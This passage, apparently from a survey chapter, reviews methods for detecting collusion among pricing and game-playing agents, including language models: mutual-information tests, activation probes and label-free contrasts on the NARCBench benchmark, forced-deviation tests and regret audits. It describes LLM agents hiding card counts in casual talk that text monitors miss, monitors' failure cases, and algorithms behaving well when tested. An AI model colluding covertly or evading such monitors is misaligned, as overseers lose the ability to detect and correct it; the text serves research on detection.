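| B | +4 | −1 | +4 |
| C | +4 | +4 | −1 |

Marginal Impact is (4 − 4) + (4 − 4) = 0 for every pair, because nobody treats one rival better than another. Total Impact is 4 + 4 − 1 − 1 = 6 for every pair, so no pair ranks above the others. Adding a row for customers, with −10 in each column, would show the harm. The outcome index would also show it, although identical learners that never react to each other can score highly on that index too.

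Even the positive Total Impact scores disappear if the value function is learned from the colluders' own games. Mazrooei proposed learning a value function from past games among the agents under investigation, but left the experiments for later work. If all those agents had always colluded, the function's estimates would already reflect high prices, and another high price would hardly change them.

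If one honest seller joined the market, the profits would no longer be equal, but ranking sellers by profit could lead an investigator to suspect the honest one. It could undercut the others and so earn more than they do.

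## Looking for dependence in moves, messages and model activations

When all the agents gain equally, comparing their results can't reveal collusion, but their choices may still depend on each other. If two agents choose independently, knowing one's move doesn't help predict the other's. An investigator can test this without estimating what any move was worth.

### Mutual information between moves

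Mutual information is the average number of bits that one agent's move reveals about another's. Let p(x, y) be the share of rounds in which A plays x and B plays y, and let p(x) and p(y) be the shares for each agent alone. Then

I(A; B) = sum over x and y of p(x, y) log₂ [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))].

The result is 0 if the moves are independent.

Suppose three programs play rock-paper-scissors in a league, and B wants A to win it. They share a secret random seed, so B can compute A's next move. In half the rounds B plays the move that loses to A, and in the rest it plays at random. Over 900 rounds, the expected counts are:

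| | B plays rock | B plays paper | B plays scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plays rock | 50 | 50 | 200 |
| A plays paper | 200 | 50 | 50 |
| A plays scissors | 50 | 200 | 50 |

Each program plays each move 300 times, so neither looks odd on its own. Independent play would put 100 rounds in every cell. The cells with 200 have twice that, and log₂ 2 = 1. The cells with 50 have half, and log₂ ½ = −1. The mutual information is therefore

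(600/900) × 1 + (300/900) × (−1) = 1/3 bit,

compared with a maximum of log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits if B always lost on purpose.

*Information theoretic approach to detect collusion in multi-agent games* (Bonjour, Aggarwal and Bhargava, 2022) proposes mutual information as a test for collusion that doesn't depend on the particular game. The paper reports that the test detected varying levels of collusion in repeated rock-paper-scissors, and that an extended version was also effective in poker, where players move in turn and can't see each other's cards.

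The amount of data such a test needs depends on how often the agents collude. The table continues the league example, and its last column gives roughly how many rounds a standard test of independence needs to have a 90% chance of catching the pair, if it wrongly flags 5% of independent pairs.

| Share of rounds in which B loses on purpose | Mutual information (bits) | Rounds needed |
|---|---|---|
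| 10% | 0.014 | 800 |
| 25% | 0.085 | 130 |
| 50% | 0.333 | 35 |

Independent programs also show a little mutual information, because chance makes the counts uneven. With three possible moves each, the measured value averages about 0.029 bits after 100 rounds. That is twice the true value for a pair that colludes in a tenth of its rounds, so a short record is too little to detect such a pair.

### Shared causes

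Two agents' moves can also be related because both react to the same thing. Two poker players often fold in the same hand because a third has bet heavily, and two sellers may raise their prices in the same week because their costs went up.

Copies of one language model are an extreme case. In the earlier example, two copies made the same move in 82% of games only because they received the same prompts. The mutual information between their moves is 0.32 bits, almost as much as between A's and B's in the league. Within either half of the prompts, it is 0.

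The investigator should therefore measure dependence separately in each situation and average the results:

I(A; B | Z) = sum over z of p(z) I(A; B | Z = z),

where Z is everything that both agents could see, such as the prompt, the public moves so far and the state of the market. This takes more data, since each situation needs enough rounds of its own. An investigator who saves data by grouping similar prompts together may again find dependence between innocent copies, because both react in the same way to the differences within a group.

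This measure can't detect some kinds of collusion. Two sellers that play grim trigger react to each other's past prices, but once the investigator holds the whole price history fixed, each seller's next price is fixed too, so the mutual information is 0. The same is true of any agents that never randomise.

Leaving out part of the record can create dependence where there was none. Suppose two players each raise in half of all hands, independently, and the investigator keeps only the hands in which at least one of them raised. In those hands, if one player didn't raise, the other must have. This selection alone increases the mutual information between their moves from 0 to 0.25 bits.

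If dependence remains after the investigator has accounted for everything both agents could see, the agents probably share something hidden, such as a private channel or the random seed that the Connect-4 programs used to recognise each other. Card games allow a more direct test. An honest player's move can depend on her own cards and the public play, but once these are fixed, it can't depend on cards that only another player has seen. The poker player who called or folded according to her partner's folded hearts would fail this test. Patent Arcade's *U.S. Pat. No. 7,604,541* describes a patented system of this kind for online games, which looks for "conditional behavior signatures" to determine whether players illegally shared hidden information. Only the game's operator can run such a test, because it requires knowing everyone's cards.

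### Prices that do not fit separate profit-seeking

Honest sellers' prices often move together, so *Hypothesis Testing Approach to Detecting Collusion in Competitive Environments* (Hespanhol and Aswani, 2020) tests whether the prices are consistent with each firm maximising its own profit. The regulator in the paper's model sees the prices and any common shock to demand, but not the firms' demand formulas.

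In their simulated market, two firms can charge up to 8. Ignoring random noise, firm 2 sells

8 + 0.4p₁ − 3p₂ + μ

units, where p₁ and p₂ are the prices and μ is the shock. With an average shock of 5 and firm 1 charging 8, firm 2 earns the most at a price of 2.70. But a higher price would send some of its customers to firm 1, and the firms' joint profit is highest when firm 2 charges 3.37. This costs firm 2 about 1.3 and earns firm 1 about 2.7.

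A price of 3.37 is not suspicious by itself. If firm 2 lost only 2.4 sales for each unit of price instead of 3, it would choose about that price without any collusion. The regulator therefore needs to see prices under many different shocks. The test has three steps:

1. Find the demand formulas that bring all the observed prices as close as possible to a competitive equilibrium.
2. Measure how far each observation still is from equilibrium. This distance is its residual.
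3. Compare the residuals with the pattern expected from competing firms that make mistakes, which here is an exponential distribution, with many small mistakes and a few large ones.

Allowing for mistakes matters because, as Hespanhol and Aswani point out, tests that demand perfect equilibrium tend to accuse too many innocent firms.

The test was run on one simulation for each of eight sample sizes. It never rejected competition when the firms competed. When they maximised their joint profit, it missed this with 10 observations but detected it at every larger size, from 20 to 500. One run per size is too few to estimate how often the test is wrong.

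The test also ignores the size of the residuals, which is useful evidence, and checks only the shape of their distribution. In the case it missed, the colluding firms' residuals averaged about 8, compared with 0.05 for the simulated competitors. The colluding firms passed because the test first fits an exponential distribution to the same residuals it checks, so large residuals pass if their distribution has roughly the right shape.

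The test only rejects competition or fails to reject it. It doesn't check whether joint profit maximisation, which the simulated colluders used, fits the prices better. The test could also reject competition for firms that price badly, coupled learners stuck at high prices, or competitors whose demand the regulator has modelled wrongly. Hespanhol and Aswani stress that a rejection does not prove collusion.

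### Probes on several language models

Language models leave more evidence than their moves. An investigator may have their messages, and whoever runs the models can also record their activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. Rose and colleagues built a benchmark called NARCBench to test whether activations reveal collusion that a reader of the messages would miss. Its three parts all have four agents in the main experiments, usually two colluders and two honest agents:

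- **Core** has 50 scenarios in which a committee chooses between two options, such as which of two patients should receive a liver. The colluders first talk in a private channel, then argue for the worse option in three rounds of public discussion.
- **Transfer** has 36 scenarios with a different structure, including code reviews, stock recommendations and news reports.
- **Stego** is a blackjack game. One colluder keeps count of the cards that have been dealt, which shows when the remaining cards favour the players, and hides the count in casual table talk. The other uses it to decide how much to bet. The pair invents a new code for each of 20 games.

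Each scenario also has a control run in which all four agents are honest. The researchers told agents to collude in every collusion run, but some agents ignored the instruction. In Core, the researchers kept only the 36 collusion runs in which both colluders voted as instructed and their messages showed coordination.

In the blackjack games, monitors that read only the public transcripts could not distinguish collusion from honest play unless they were given examples. Even with examples, Claude Sonnet caught only 11 of the 20 colluding pairs.

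To read the activations, Rose and colleagues trained a linear probe on the Core runs. It multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results, with weights chosen so that colluders score high and honest agents score low. The next step is to combine the scores of all four agents. Suppose they are 2.1, 1.7, 0.2 and −0.4. One method, Peak Suspicion, takes the highest score, 2.1. Another, Deception Split, subtracts the average of the two lowest from the average of the two highest:

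(2.1 + 1.7)/2 − (0.2 − 0.4)/2 = 1.9 + 0.1 = 2.0.

A third method, the Asymmetry Probe, trains a classifier on the scores' average, variance, range and split. Sorted Concatenation orders the agents by score, joins their activations into one list, compresses it and trains a classifier on the result. Activation Alignment measures how similar the four agents' activations are, averaged over all six pairs, and doesn't use the scores.

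The best method depends on how many agents collude and how strongly their collusion shows. If one agent stands out, the highest score is a good guide. If two stand out slightly, combining their scores helps. If all four agents collude and each scores 2, Deception Split gives 0, as does a comparison of profits when every seat colludes. The researchers know of no test that is best in all cases.

They report results as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen collusion run scores higher than a randomly chosen control run, counting ties as half. If three collusion runs score 9, 7 and 4 and two control runs score 5 and 2, the collusion run scores higher in five of the six comparisons, so the AUROC is 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

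The table shows the lowest and highest AUROC among the five methods. For Core, the researchers trained the probe on 16 of the 17 subject areas and tested it on the remaining one. For Transfer and Stego, they trained it on Core alone.

| Model | Core | Transfer | Stego |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 1.00 | 0.48–0.88 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.97–1.00 | 0.73–0.93 | 0.99–1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0.95–1.00 | 0.58–0.86 | 0.76–1.00 |
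| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.91–1.00 | 0.56–0.72 | 0.40–0.99 |

The highest figures somewhat overstate how well detection would work in practice, because someone monitoring agents has to choose a method before knowing which will work. On GPT-OSS-20B, for example, Activation Alignment reached 0.99 in the blackjack games, while Deception Split did worse than guessing.

A method with a good AUROC can also have a poor detection rate when false alarms have to be rare. With Llama-3.1-70B and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the best method caught only 38% of the collusion runs in Transfer, but all of those in Stego. These are rough estimates, since Transfer has only 36 control runs and Stego has 20.

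A monitor could get more out of weak evidence by watching for longer, but every extra check is another chance of a false alarm. Rose and colleagues describe a solution that works like a series of bets. The monitor starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it after each round by a number that depends on the new evidence and averages at most 1 if nobody is colluding. If the monitor raises the alarm when the stake reaches 100, the probability of a false alarm is at most 1%, however long it watches. If each round of real collusion doubled the stake, the alarm would come after seven rounds. The researchers left large-scale tests to future work.

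### Collusion or the instruction to collude?

The colluders in NARCBench had different instructions from the honest agents, so the probes may have learned to detect the instructions rather than the collusion. To guard against this, Rose and colleagues varied the wording across scenarios and gave all four agents the same final question before recording their activations. They also trained a probe on two random groups of honest agents, and it couldn't tell them apart. But this only shows that the procedure doesn't find differences between agents with similar instructions. The main probe may still detect the colluders' instructions, which were in their prompts when the activations were recorded.

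Tests without such instructions gave much weaker results. In one, two agents checked each other's work, but a software fault kept them from sending enough of it for a proper check. Some approved the work anyway. The researchers labelled 229 of the 480 rounds as collusive, but the agents openly admitted it in their written reasons in only two of these. Sorted Concatenation, trained on Core, reached an AUROC of 0.73 and Activation Alignment reached 0.64, while the other three methods were no better than guessing.

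It is unclear how much collusion occurred. The researchers labelled a round collusive if at least one agent colluded, although their definition requires two, and they acknowledge that the agents may have judged badly rather than colluded. The low scores could therefore come from poor probes, poor labels or both.

### Comparing a pair with the rest of the table

The probes need labelled examples of collusion, which may not exist for a new kind of collusion. *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (Molinari and Bettineschi, 2026) uses the NARCBench scenarios to test a method that needs no labelled examples. The method first translates each agent's activations into a weighted list of words that the model is inclined to say at that point, whether or not it says them. The paper calls the space of these lists the J-space. The method then looks for words that two agents share more with each other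 than with any other agent in the scenario.

For each word, let z be its share of an agent's total weight. The amount that agents i and j share is

g(i, j) = √(zᵢ zⱼ),

and the pair's contrast is g(i, j) minus the average amount that i and j share with the other agents, or 0 if that is negative. Suppose the word "secret" has a share of 0.16 for A and B and 0.01 for C and D. A and B share 0.16 with each other and √(0.16 × 0.01) = 0.04 with each outsider, so their contrast is 0.12. If all four agents are discussing a patient and "patient" has a share of 0.09 for each of them, every pair shares 0.09 and every contrast is 0. The method therefore cancels out whatever the shared conversation puts into every agent's activations.

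Each pair's score is the average of its contrasts over the words that stood out for that pair. The highest-scoring pair determines the run's score. The table compares the results with those of the trained probes, averaged over four models.

| AUROC | Core | Transfer | Stego |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained probes | 0.993 | 0.729 | 0.999 |
| Pair contrast, no labels | 0.921 | 0.519 | 0.991 |

The contrast improved with more of the conversation, from 0.78 after one round of Core to 0.92 after three. It was close to chance on Transfer, which had only one observation of each agent and gave the agents different roles. Two honest code reviewers, for example, can appear to be colluding because they share words that the author of the code doesn't use.

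With four agents, the method can separate the colluding pair from the other two agents, but an operator would still have to find out which pair is colluding. If A and B share words that C and D lack, C and D may also share words that A and B lack, so either pair can rank first. In the collusion runs that the method flagged at a 5% false-alarm rate, the top-ranked pair was either the colluders or the other two agents in 99% of cases for Core and 100% for Stego, compared with a third if the pair were picked at random.

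Just before replying, 86 of 100 colluders in Core had words related to misrepresentation, concealment or remorse on their lists, compared with 33 of the same agents when they had honest instructions. Some difference was almost guaranteed, though, because Molinari and Bettineschi compiled these groups of words from the ones that were unusually common among the colluders. The pair contrast doesn't use these groups.

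A second experiment shows that the receiving agent's reading of the signal depends on its activations, which a correlation alone could not establish. In the blackjack games, the researchers swapped the strengths of "HOT" and "Negative", two words for the card count, in the receiving agent's activations. The agent then read 57% of negative counts as hot, compared with 2% without the swap. Swapping random pairs of words had no such effect.

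However, the pair contrast only removes causes that all the agents at the table share. The two colluders also shared secret instructions, while no agent in the control runs had a private briefing. Two honest agents who had both read the same confidential file might produce a similar contrast. Control runs with such a pair would show whether the method detects collusion or only shared private information.

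### What each method requires

| Method | Records | What else the investigator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | Moves of both agents | What both could see when they moved |
| Dependence on hidden cards | Moves and everyone's cards | Enough comparable situations |
| Test for separate profit-seeking | Prices and demand shocks | A suitable form for the demand formula |
| Text monitor | Transcripts | Often, examples of the kind of signal |
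| Trained probes | Activations of every agent | Labelled examples of collusion |
| Pair contrast | Activations of every agent | Agents with similar roles that run the same model |

To obtain activations, an investigator needs the weights of every agent's model and the full text each agent received, including its private instructions. The activations can be computed later from saved transcripts, as Molinari and Bettineschi did to compare the detectors. A company that runs all the agents in its own software pipeline can do this, and so can anyone running open-weight models. A model's provider can do it for agents that use its models.

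If competing sellers on a marketplace use models from different providers, probably nobody has access to all the models' activations. Even if somebody did, the pair contrast wouldn't work, because it compares words within a single model's J-space. The marketplace's operator would have the prices and perhaps the sellers' messages.

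## Making one seat deviate

If no seller has cut its price, someone who controls the game can force a cut and observe how another seller responds, as Calvano and colleagues did with Q-learners. Tran and Yu developed this into a fuller procedure that also works on language models.

### The procedure

The tester has to be able to copy the game and every agent in it. The steps are:

1. Let the agents play until their behaviour settles. Then save the game, including each agent's memory and the random numbers it will use next.
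2. Make a copy of the saved game.
3. In the copy, replace one seat's move for one round. After that, let all the agents choose for themselves in both versions.
4. Measure how differently the other seats play in the two versions.
5. Compare this response with that of a player who merely best-responds, meaning that it maximises its payoff in the current round.
6. Add up the deviator's discounted payoffs in both versions. The deviation paid if the total is higher in the copy.

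Suppose two sellers both charge 1.81, and the tester makes one of them charge 1.63 in the copy. If the other seller then charges 1.63 in the copy and still charges 1.81 in the original, it has matched the whole cut, a response of 1 per unit. In the pricing game of Calvano and colleagues, a seller that only best-responds matches 0.29 to 0.44 of a cut, depending on the prices, so a larger response suggests punishment.

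Using the same random numbers in both versions removes much of the luck from the comparison, like replaying the same deals in poker. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the two versions would otherwise diverge even if nobody deviated.

### A single defection in the prisoner's dilemma

Suppose two players have been cooperating in a game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The tester makes one of them defect once and then cooperate again. The table shows what that player earns.

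| Round | No deviation | Against tit-for-tat | Against an unconditional cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Next round | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Later rounds | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Discounted gain | | 2 − 3δ | 2 |

The defection reduces the player's payoff against tit-for-tat if the discount factor δ is above 2/3. It loses 0.7 at δ = 0.9 but gains 0.5 at δ = 0.5, so tit-for-tat deters only patient players. Against the unconditional cooperator, the defection gains 2 at any δ.

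The result also depends on what the deviator does afterwards. If it too plays tit-for-tat, the players take turns defecting, and its gain becomes

2 − 3δ + 2δ² − 3δ³ + … = (2 − 3δ)/(1 − δ²).

The threshold is still 2/3, but at δ = 0.9 the loss grows to about 3.7. A tester who stopped after three rounds would measure a gain of 0.92, because the deviator is ahead in every odd round. The test therefore has to run long enough to capture the full response.

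### Checking the test itself

Tran and Yu also ran the test without a deviation to see how much the two versions differ by chance. The rival's moves matched in 94% to 98% of calls with models on the researchers' own machines, but in only 23% to 45% with models on OpenAI's servers, which don't guarantee repeatable answers. The average difference was close to zero in both cases, so the mismatches add noise but no clear bias.

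One check used agents that cannot collude. A lone trader has nobody to collude with, and an agent that cares only about the current round has no reason to fear punishment in later rounds. If such agents reach the same outcome as the agents under test, that outcome can arise without collusion. Another check was to multiply all the money amounts by ten. This doesn't change the competition, so the outcome index should stay the same unless the agents follow a fixed rule about numbers.

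The test must also detect agents that punish price cuts. Q-learners in the pricing game responded to a forced price cut with a cut 1.3 times as large, and the forced cut lost money. Copies of the language model Qwen3-8B that were instructed to punish price cuts lowered their own prices by 1.72 for each unit of the forced cut.

But in a second market, the test missed agents instructed to punish deviation when those agents could see only the total of everyone's orders. Random orders often set off their punishments, and they hardly reacted to the real deviation. A negative result is therefore weak evidence that the other agents don't punish deviation if they can't see what the deviator did.

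### The markets and the agents

That second market is the Kyle market, a standard economic model of trading on private information. In each period, two traders privately learn how far an asset's value is from its average. Other people trade at random. A market maker sees only the total of all orders and sets a price in proportion to it, so when one of the two traders buys more, the price rises for both.

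Suppose the asset is worth 1 more than average. In the competitive equilibrium, each trader orders 0.71, the price rises by 0.67 on average, and each earns 0.24. If both order only 0.53, the price rises by 0.5 and each earns 0.27. One of them could then earn 0.30 by ordering 0.80 while the other still orders 0.53. The traders are therefore colluding only if each would respond to a larger order by trading more aggressively.

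Tran and Yu tested three kinds of agent: Q-learners, language models trained in these markets, and thirteen language models that were only prompted. The trained models were small, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. In the main training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model plays a group of games with the same random draws and becomes more likely to repeat choices that earned more than the group's average. Training credited each price with later profits as well as current ones, so the model could in principle learn that undercutting leads to punishment.

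### What the trained models learned

Before training, the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, charged far more than the monopoly price and earned 13% of the competitive profit. Tran and Yu trained it in the pricing game against three kinds of rival:

- a copy of itself
- a tit-for-tat program, which charges whatever the model charged in the previous period
- a "cheater", which starts at the monopoly price and, from the third period on, undercuts it by 10% to 25% about half the time.

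Afterwards they paired each trained model with a copy of itself and forced one of the two to cut its price by 10%. The table shows the first training run of each kind. The last column covers nine periods with δ = 0.95 and is given as a share of one period's competitive profit.

| Training rival | Price against a copy | Response per unit of cut | Gain from the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Itself | 1.50 | 0.00 | −0.08 |
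| Tit-for-tat | 2.00 | 0.00 | +0.39 |
| Cheater | 2.00 | 1.00 | −0.18 |

In self-play, the model learned to ignore its rival and add 0.50 to its cost, close to the competitive markup of 0.47. When the researchers multiplied costs and prices by ten, it still added about 0.50, although the competitive markup was now 4.73. Forcing one seat to cut its price lost money even though the rival did not respond, because undercutting a nearly competitive price gains little. An unprofitable deviation therefore doesn't prove that the rival punished it.

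The other two pairs both charged twice their cost, slightly above the monopoly price of 1.92, and earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit. Only the pair trained against the cheater enforced its high price. The model trained against tit-for-tat had learned not to undercut, but it had never faced a rival that cut first, so it had not learned to respond to a price cut. The model trained against the cheater had learned to copy its rival's last price, so two copies of it punished each other's cuts.

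Fish and colleagues regressed each price on the rival's previous price. That method could not have distinguished the two pairs, because the prices almost never changed. When Tran and Yu put one model of each kind in the same market, the deviation test identified the enforcer. The cheater-trained model followed the other model's cut in full, and the cut lost 0.49. The other model ignored a cut, and that cut gained 0.40.

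### How strong the enforcement was

Copying a price cut is a mild punishment. The next table uses the pricing game's demand formula for a market of 100 customers, with both sellers starting at 2.00. One seller cuts its price for one period. In the next period, it returns to 2.00 and the other seller copies the cut.

| Price after the cut | Gain in the first period | Loss in the next period |
|---|---|---|
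| 1.90 (5% lower) | 5.1 | 4.7 |
| 1.80 (10% lower) | 8.8 | 9.7 |
| 1.60 (20% lower) | 9.4 | 19.0 |

The 5% cut is profitable even though the rival copies it, and the 20% cut clearly isn't. The 10% cut gains 8.8 − 9.7δ, so it loses money only if δ is above 0.91. The same calculation gives 2 − 3δ for tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma. In the experiment, small cuts also usually raised profit and 20% cuts lowered it. Either seller could gain by charging slightly less, so the pair was not playing an equilibrium.

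The 10% cut was so close to the threshold that the result varied between training runs. Tran and Yu repeated the training against the cheater nine times from different random seeds. Seven of the resulting pairs kept their prices high. The forced cut lost money in four of these, though only narrowly in two. It paid in the other three because the copies took turns charging the low price, so the deviator was repeatedly the cheaper seller. The remaining two pairs ended up pricing at or below cost. Four successes in nine runs are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 14% to 79%.

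Copying the cheater's price cut earned more in the next period than staying at the high price. The training did not reward the model for enforcing a cartel, but two companies that used it to set their prices could still end up with an enforced cartel.

### The price war that training missed

If the model answered the cheater's price cut with a price at least 0.1 below both the cheater's price and the competitive price, the cheater stopped undercutting for ten periods. This price war initially lost the model 27% of one period's competitive profit, but responding this way to every cut would have earned it 5% more than copying over a 16-period game.

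None of the language models learned to use a price war unaided, because they hardly ever tried one. In each of the nine runs, Qwen3-0.6B started a price war only 5 to 23 times in about 40,000 responses to a price cut. Larger untrained models with up to 32 billion parameters didn't try it more often. Q-learners begin by trying every price at random, and 49 of 50 learned to use a price war, but they needed about 30 times as much experience.

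The researchers then replaced one answer in ten with a price war during training, and the model learned to wage price wars in all four runs. But in three of them, copies of the model did so only in situations like those in training, such as after a cut from the monopoly price or early in a game. At the price where these copies settled, a 10% cut still paid. In the fourth run, the copies answered a 10% cut with a price war, and every cut the researchers tried lost money.

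The same copies ignored an opportunity to start a price war in one situation but started one in another, which makes it harder to conclude from one test that a model doesn't punish.

### Low trading without a cartel

In the Kyle market, Qwen3-0.6B learned in self-play to order a quantity equal to the asset's value. With a lot of random trading, this earned it 1.15 times the competitive profit, about what a cartel would earn. But its copy didn't respond to a forced deviation, and the model ordered the same amount when it traded alone. In a separate run with less random trading, it learned the same rule, which there meant trading far more aggressively than in the competitive equilibrium.

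Q-learners also traded less than competitors would, with volume 86% of the way from the competitive level to the cartel's. When one was forced to deviate, it gained 23% of a period's competitive profit, and its rival again didn't react. Q-learners that counted only the current period's profit traded even less, so the threat of punishment can't explain the result. Tran and Yu trace it to chance losses during learning. Random trading sometimes made a large order lose money, and the learners then stopped trying large orders. The effect disappeared when the learners updated their estimates for every order they could have made.

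### Prompted models and what they wrote

In the trading market, Tran and Yu ran 140 deviation tests on language models that had not been instructed to punish. Two tests showed a significant response, about as many as chance would produce.

In the pricing game, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was the only one of nine prompted agents that punished a price cut. It matched a 10% cut in full, while the same model instructed to care only about the current period did not. The agent that punished still reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions, and its average profit was not significantly above the competitive level. So an agent can punish price cuts without managing to form a cartel.

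GPT-5.2 mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46% of its responses. Open-weight models did so in up to 16%, but none of them retaliated when the researchers forced a price cut. In a version of the trading market with messages, copies of Qwen3-8B proposed acting together in about four fifths of their messages, but they made no threats and did not respond to deviations. A monitor who relied on what the agents wrote would have suspected several cartels in which no agent punished deviations.

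Fish and colleagues' regression also gave a false positive. It produced a coefficient of 0.21 on the rival's last price for gpt-oss-20b, even though the model was instructed to consider only current profit and so had no reason to punish.

### How often a deviation paid

Frick's experiment with pricing algorithms produced different results on how common enforcement is. The algorithms were soft actor-critic learners, which use neural networks to choose from a continuous range of prices, so what they learn about one price also affects nearby ones. Frick trained 100 pairs for 50,000 periods, compared with about a million for the Q-learners of Calvano and colleagues. He then stopped the learning, let each pair settle for 50 periods, and forced one seller to charge its one-period best response.

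The table shows how often the deviation was unprofitable at different stages of training. Gains are averages over the 100 periods starting with the deviation.

| Training periods | Deviations that did not pay | Median gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 41% | 0.0012% |
| 30,000 | 29% | 0.0071% |
| 50,000 | 36% | 0.0029% |

Deviations were most often unprofitable at 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to the competitive level and undercutting could gain little. So only the later figures are evidence of punishment, and only when combined with the rival's response. In the pairs that passed the test at 50,000 periods, the rival cut its price for one period and then gradually raised it back to its old level.

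Averaging over 100 periods also makes the gains look smaller. A median gain of 0.0029% is about 0.3% of a single period's profit. That is still far below the 39% of a period's competitive profit gained by a cut against Tran and Yu's tit-for-tat-trained model. Many of Frick's pairs were therefore close to an equilibrium but did not quite reach one.

Frick's 36% is much lower than the figure for Calvano and colleagues' Q-learners, where at least 95% of price cuts were unprofitable. The two figures measure somewhat different things, since Frick's algorithms maximise average profit and don't discount the future. In about a fifth of the simulations where deviating was profitable, there was some punishment, but not enough to deter it. With three sellers, 30% of sessions passed the test.

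The choice of algorithm also mattered. Proximal policy optimisation, another common method, reached more than 80% of the possible collusive gain after only 5,000 periods. But Frick found that it charged high prices whatever its rival did. Judged by profits alone, it would have ranked as the most successful colluder.

### What one forced move can miss

A policy might punish only large or repeated deviations. One of Frick's pairs, for example, did not punish small price cuts but responded to large ones by dropping to a price near the competitive level. When Frick repeated the deviation for five periods, 83% of the deviations that had been unprofitable when made once were still unprofitable. The gains from the rest were tiny.

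Small changes in conditions can also change the result. Tran and Yu added the line "Reference price: 1.34." to the prompts of trained models, and many of the models charged exactly that price from the first period. When they multiplied the money amounts by ten, some pairs that had held high prices stopped doing so. A test under one set of conditions therefore may not show how the same agents would behave under another.

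The researchers acknowledge other limits. Both markets are highly simplified, and the models they trained were small. They tested few frontier models, and their follow-up test of GPT-5.2 covered only the two sessions that had reached high prices. The test also requires a market that can be copied. A regulator examining agents already in use would need to simulate their market, or accept less precise results by comparing deviations across similar real markets.

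*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) raises a further objection to simulated tests. A real pricing program may use so much information that a regulator can test it in only a tiny share of possible situations. Its designer could also make it behave well whenever it detects a test, as Volkswagen did with its diesel engines.

### Regret from a seller's own record

The alternative that Hartline and colleagues propose uses the record that a pricing algorithm leaves while it is in use. The regulator asks how much more the seller would have earned by replacing each price it charged with another, if everyone else's prices had stayed the same. This amount is the seller's calibrated regret:

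max over σ of the average over rounds t of [uₜ(σ(pₜ)) − uₜ(pₜ)],

where pₜ is the seller's price in round t, uₜ is its profit at a given price in that round, and σ is a rule that replaces each price with another. If the regret shrinks towards zero over time, the seller has learned to best-respond to the market, and Hartline and colleagues count this as evidence that it isn't colluding.

The regulator has to consider each price a seller charged separately. In an example from the paper, two sellers with costs of 0.1 and 0.2 face buyers who value each product at a random amount between 0 and 1. Seller 2 always charges 0.66. Seller 1 can tell which buyers value both products at 0.5 or less, and charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66. Over 1,000 buyers, she earns about 178.0. She would earn 177.3 with the best single price, so a regulator who compared her only with single prices would find no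 regret. But she would earn about 191 if she kept the 0.30 price and replaced 0.66 with 0.60.

Unlike the forced deviation test, regret is calculated as if the other players would not have reacted. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player with a long record of mutual cooperation could have earned 5 instead of 3 in each round, so its regret is 2 per round, whether its partner plays tit-for-tat or cooperates unconditionally. At δ = 0.9, defecting once would lose the player 0.7 against tit-for-tat but gain it 2 against an unconditional cooperator.

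A regret audit can therefore find high prices, including those of coupled learners, whether or not anyone enforces them, but it doesn't show whether anyone does. Hartline and colleagues see no need for this distinction. They argue that a regulator can require vanishing regret of every seller because good algorithms that achieve it already exist. A seller can meet this standard whatever its competitors do, and the regulator doesn't have to read its code.

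For the audit, the regulator must estimate what the seller would have earned at other prices. The seller can make this possible by occasionally trying other prices at random and recording the probability of each. If it charged a price with probability 0.1, the regulator counts each sale at that price ten times, which gives a correct estimate on average. The original audit required the seller to have some chance of charging every price in every round. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) relaxes this requirement so that sellers can avoid prices they already know to be bad.

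The regulator may also not know the seller's costs, so the audit uses whichever plausible cost gives the lowest regret. For example, suppose two sellers in the pricing game of Calvano and colleagues both charge the monopoly price of 1.92. Their cost is 1, but if it were about 1.53, 1.92 would be each seller's best response to the other. If the regulator can't rule out a cost of 1.53, both sellers pass. Experiments in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* confirm that a regulator who knows very little about costs may fail to detect prices above the competitive level.

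### Games that reveal hidden partners

An investigator can also design a game in which only colluders would want to deviate from a suggested move. *Deviate or Not* (Xu, Feng and Fang, 2024) describes a platform that repeatedly gives agents a game, suggests a move to each, and observes which agents want to deviate. The basic game tests whether agent j belongs to the same coalition as agent i. Agent j can do nothing, as suggested, or give up 1 so that agent i gains 2. If they share their winnings, deviating gains them 1 in total, so j deviates. Otherwise, j would only lose 1.

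The platform can combine many of these games into one. If it offers agent j the chance to help several others, j deviates only if at least one of them is a partner. The platform can then halve the list and repeat the offer, and it can do this for all agents at once.

Suppose there are four agents, and the hidden coalitions are 1 with 4 and 2 with 3. In the first round, each agent can help any agent with a lower number. Agents 3 and 4 want to deviate, which shows that each has a partner with a lower number. In the second round, both can help only agent 1. Agent 4 deviates again, which identifies agent 1 as its partner. Agent 3 doesn't, so its partner must be agent 2.

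This method finds all the coalitions among n agents in log₂ n + 2 rounds, or about 12 rounds for 1,000 agents. An earlier method observed only whether any agent wanted to deviate, and the number of rounds it needed grew in proportion to n log n. A platform that can run only auctions needs more rounds than one that can design any game, because each auction has only one winner. With auctions, the method of Xu and colleagues takes up to (1 + log₂ n)(1 + c) + 1 rounds, where c is the size of the largest coalition. For 1,000 bidders and coalitions of at most three, the maximum is about 45 rounds.

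The method assumes that partners share their winnings and always choose what is best for the coalition. Mazrooei's poker agents would also reveal themselves, since a partner's gain of 2 is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 to them, more than the 1 they give up. But partners who recognised the test could hide by refusing to help each other, and they would lose little by doing so. Sellers who keep their own profits and rely on the threat of a price war would have no reason to pay for a rival's gain, so the game would not reveal them. An agent that helped everyone would likely be mistaken for a coalition partner of every other agent.

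## Whether the cooperation belongs to the agent or to the pair

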